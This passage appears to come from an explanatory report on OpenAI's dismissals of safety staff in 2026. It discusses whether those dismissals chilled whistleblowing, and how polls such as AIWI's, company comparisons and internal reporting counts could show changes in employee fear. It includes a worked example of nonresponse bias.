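In a similar earlier dispute, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed a plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT, according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false".

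These cases are hard to classify in a survey, because whether the three researchers experienced discipline or retaliation depends on whether OpenAI's account or theirs is right. Even if theirs is right, they might not call themselves whistleblowers, since they say they were doing their jobs. AIWI's 2026 poll would exclude them anyway, because former employees can't take part.

The dismissals could also frighten colleagues even if OpenAI acted properly. Other employees can't see the investigation file, but they can see that people who dealt with outside safety groups lost their jobs, and they may not know which of their own emails would count as misconduct. Korbak and colleagues argued that this uncertainty was already making OpenAI staff afraid to speak. They may have heard this from former colleagues, but they gave no numbers, and the claim supports their own case.

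Wang had signed *Pacing the Frontier* two months earlier, and the three researchers' letter credits her with coining the term "pacing". There is no sign that OpenAI dismissed her for signing. Its chief scientist had also signed, as had 394 of its employees in all, by the three researchers' count. But her dismissal shows that a company's approval of a letter does not protect those who signed it in a later dispute over something else.

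### Surveys before and after October 2026

No poll seems to have measured whether fear at OpenAI changed after the dismissals. AIWI's first poll and Koch's account of his conversations date from 2025, so they can't show any effect. An OpenAI employee who expected only subtle retaliation in 2025 might now expect dismissal.

AIWI's second poll could be more useful because it opened by June 2026. If it was still collecting answers in October, AIWI could compare answers given before and after the dismissals. But AIWI would need to know when each person answered, and its contradictory statements about metadata make it unclear whether it does.

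Even with dates, comparing polls from before and after a dismissal could be badly misleading. Suppose that before the dismissal, 3,000 of a lab's 10,000 employees are afraid, and 1% of both the frightened employees and the others answer a poll. The pollster hears from 30 frightened employees and 70 others, and correctly reports that 30% are afraid. After the dismissal, 5,000 are afraid, but only 0.4% of them dare to answer, compared with 1% of the rest. The pollster hears from 20 frightened employees and 50 others, and reports a slight fall to 29%, although the number of frightened employees has risen by two-thirds.

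Comparing OpenAI with the other companies in the poll would help separate the effect of the dismissals from the effect of industry-wide events. If expected retaliation rose at OpenAI and stayed level at Anthropic and Meta, the dismissals would be a plausible cause. The comparison would be imperfect because staff at the other companies read the same news and some have friends at OpenAI. AIWI has also promised respondents not to use the survey to compare companies, so publishing the result might break that promise.

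OpenAI could also check its internal reporting channel, which should show how many safety concerns arrived each month before and after October. A sharp drop could mean that staff were afraid, had fewer problems to report, or had started taking their concerns elsewhere. If the number of reports held steady and people were still willing to sign them, that would be some evidence against the researchers' warning. OpenAI does not appear to have published the monthly totals or how many reports were signed.
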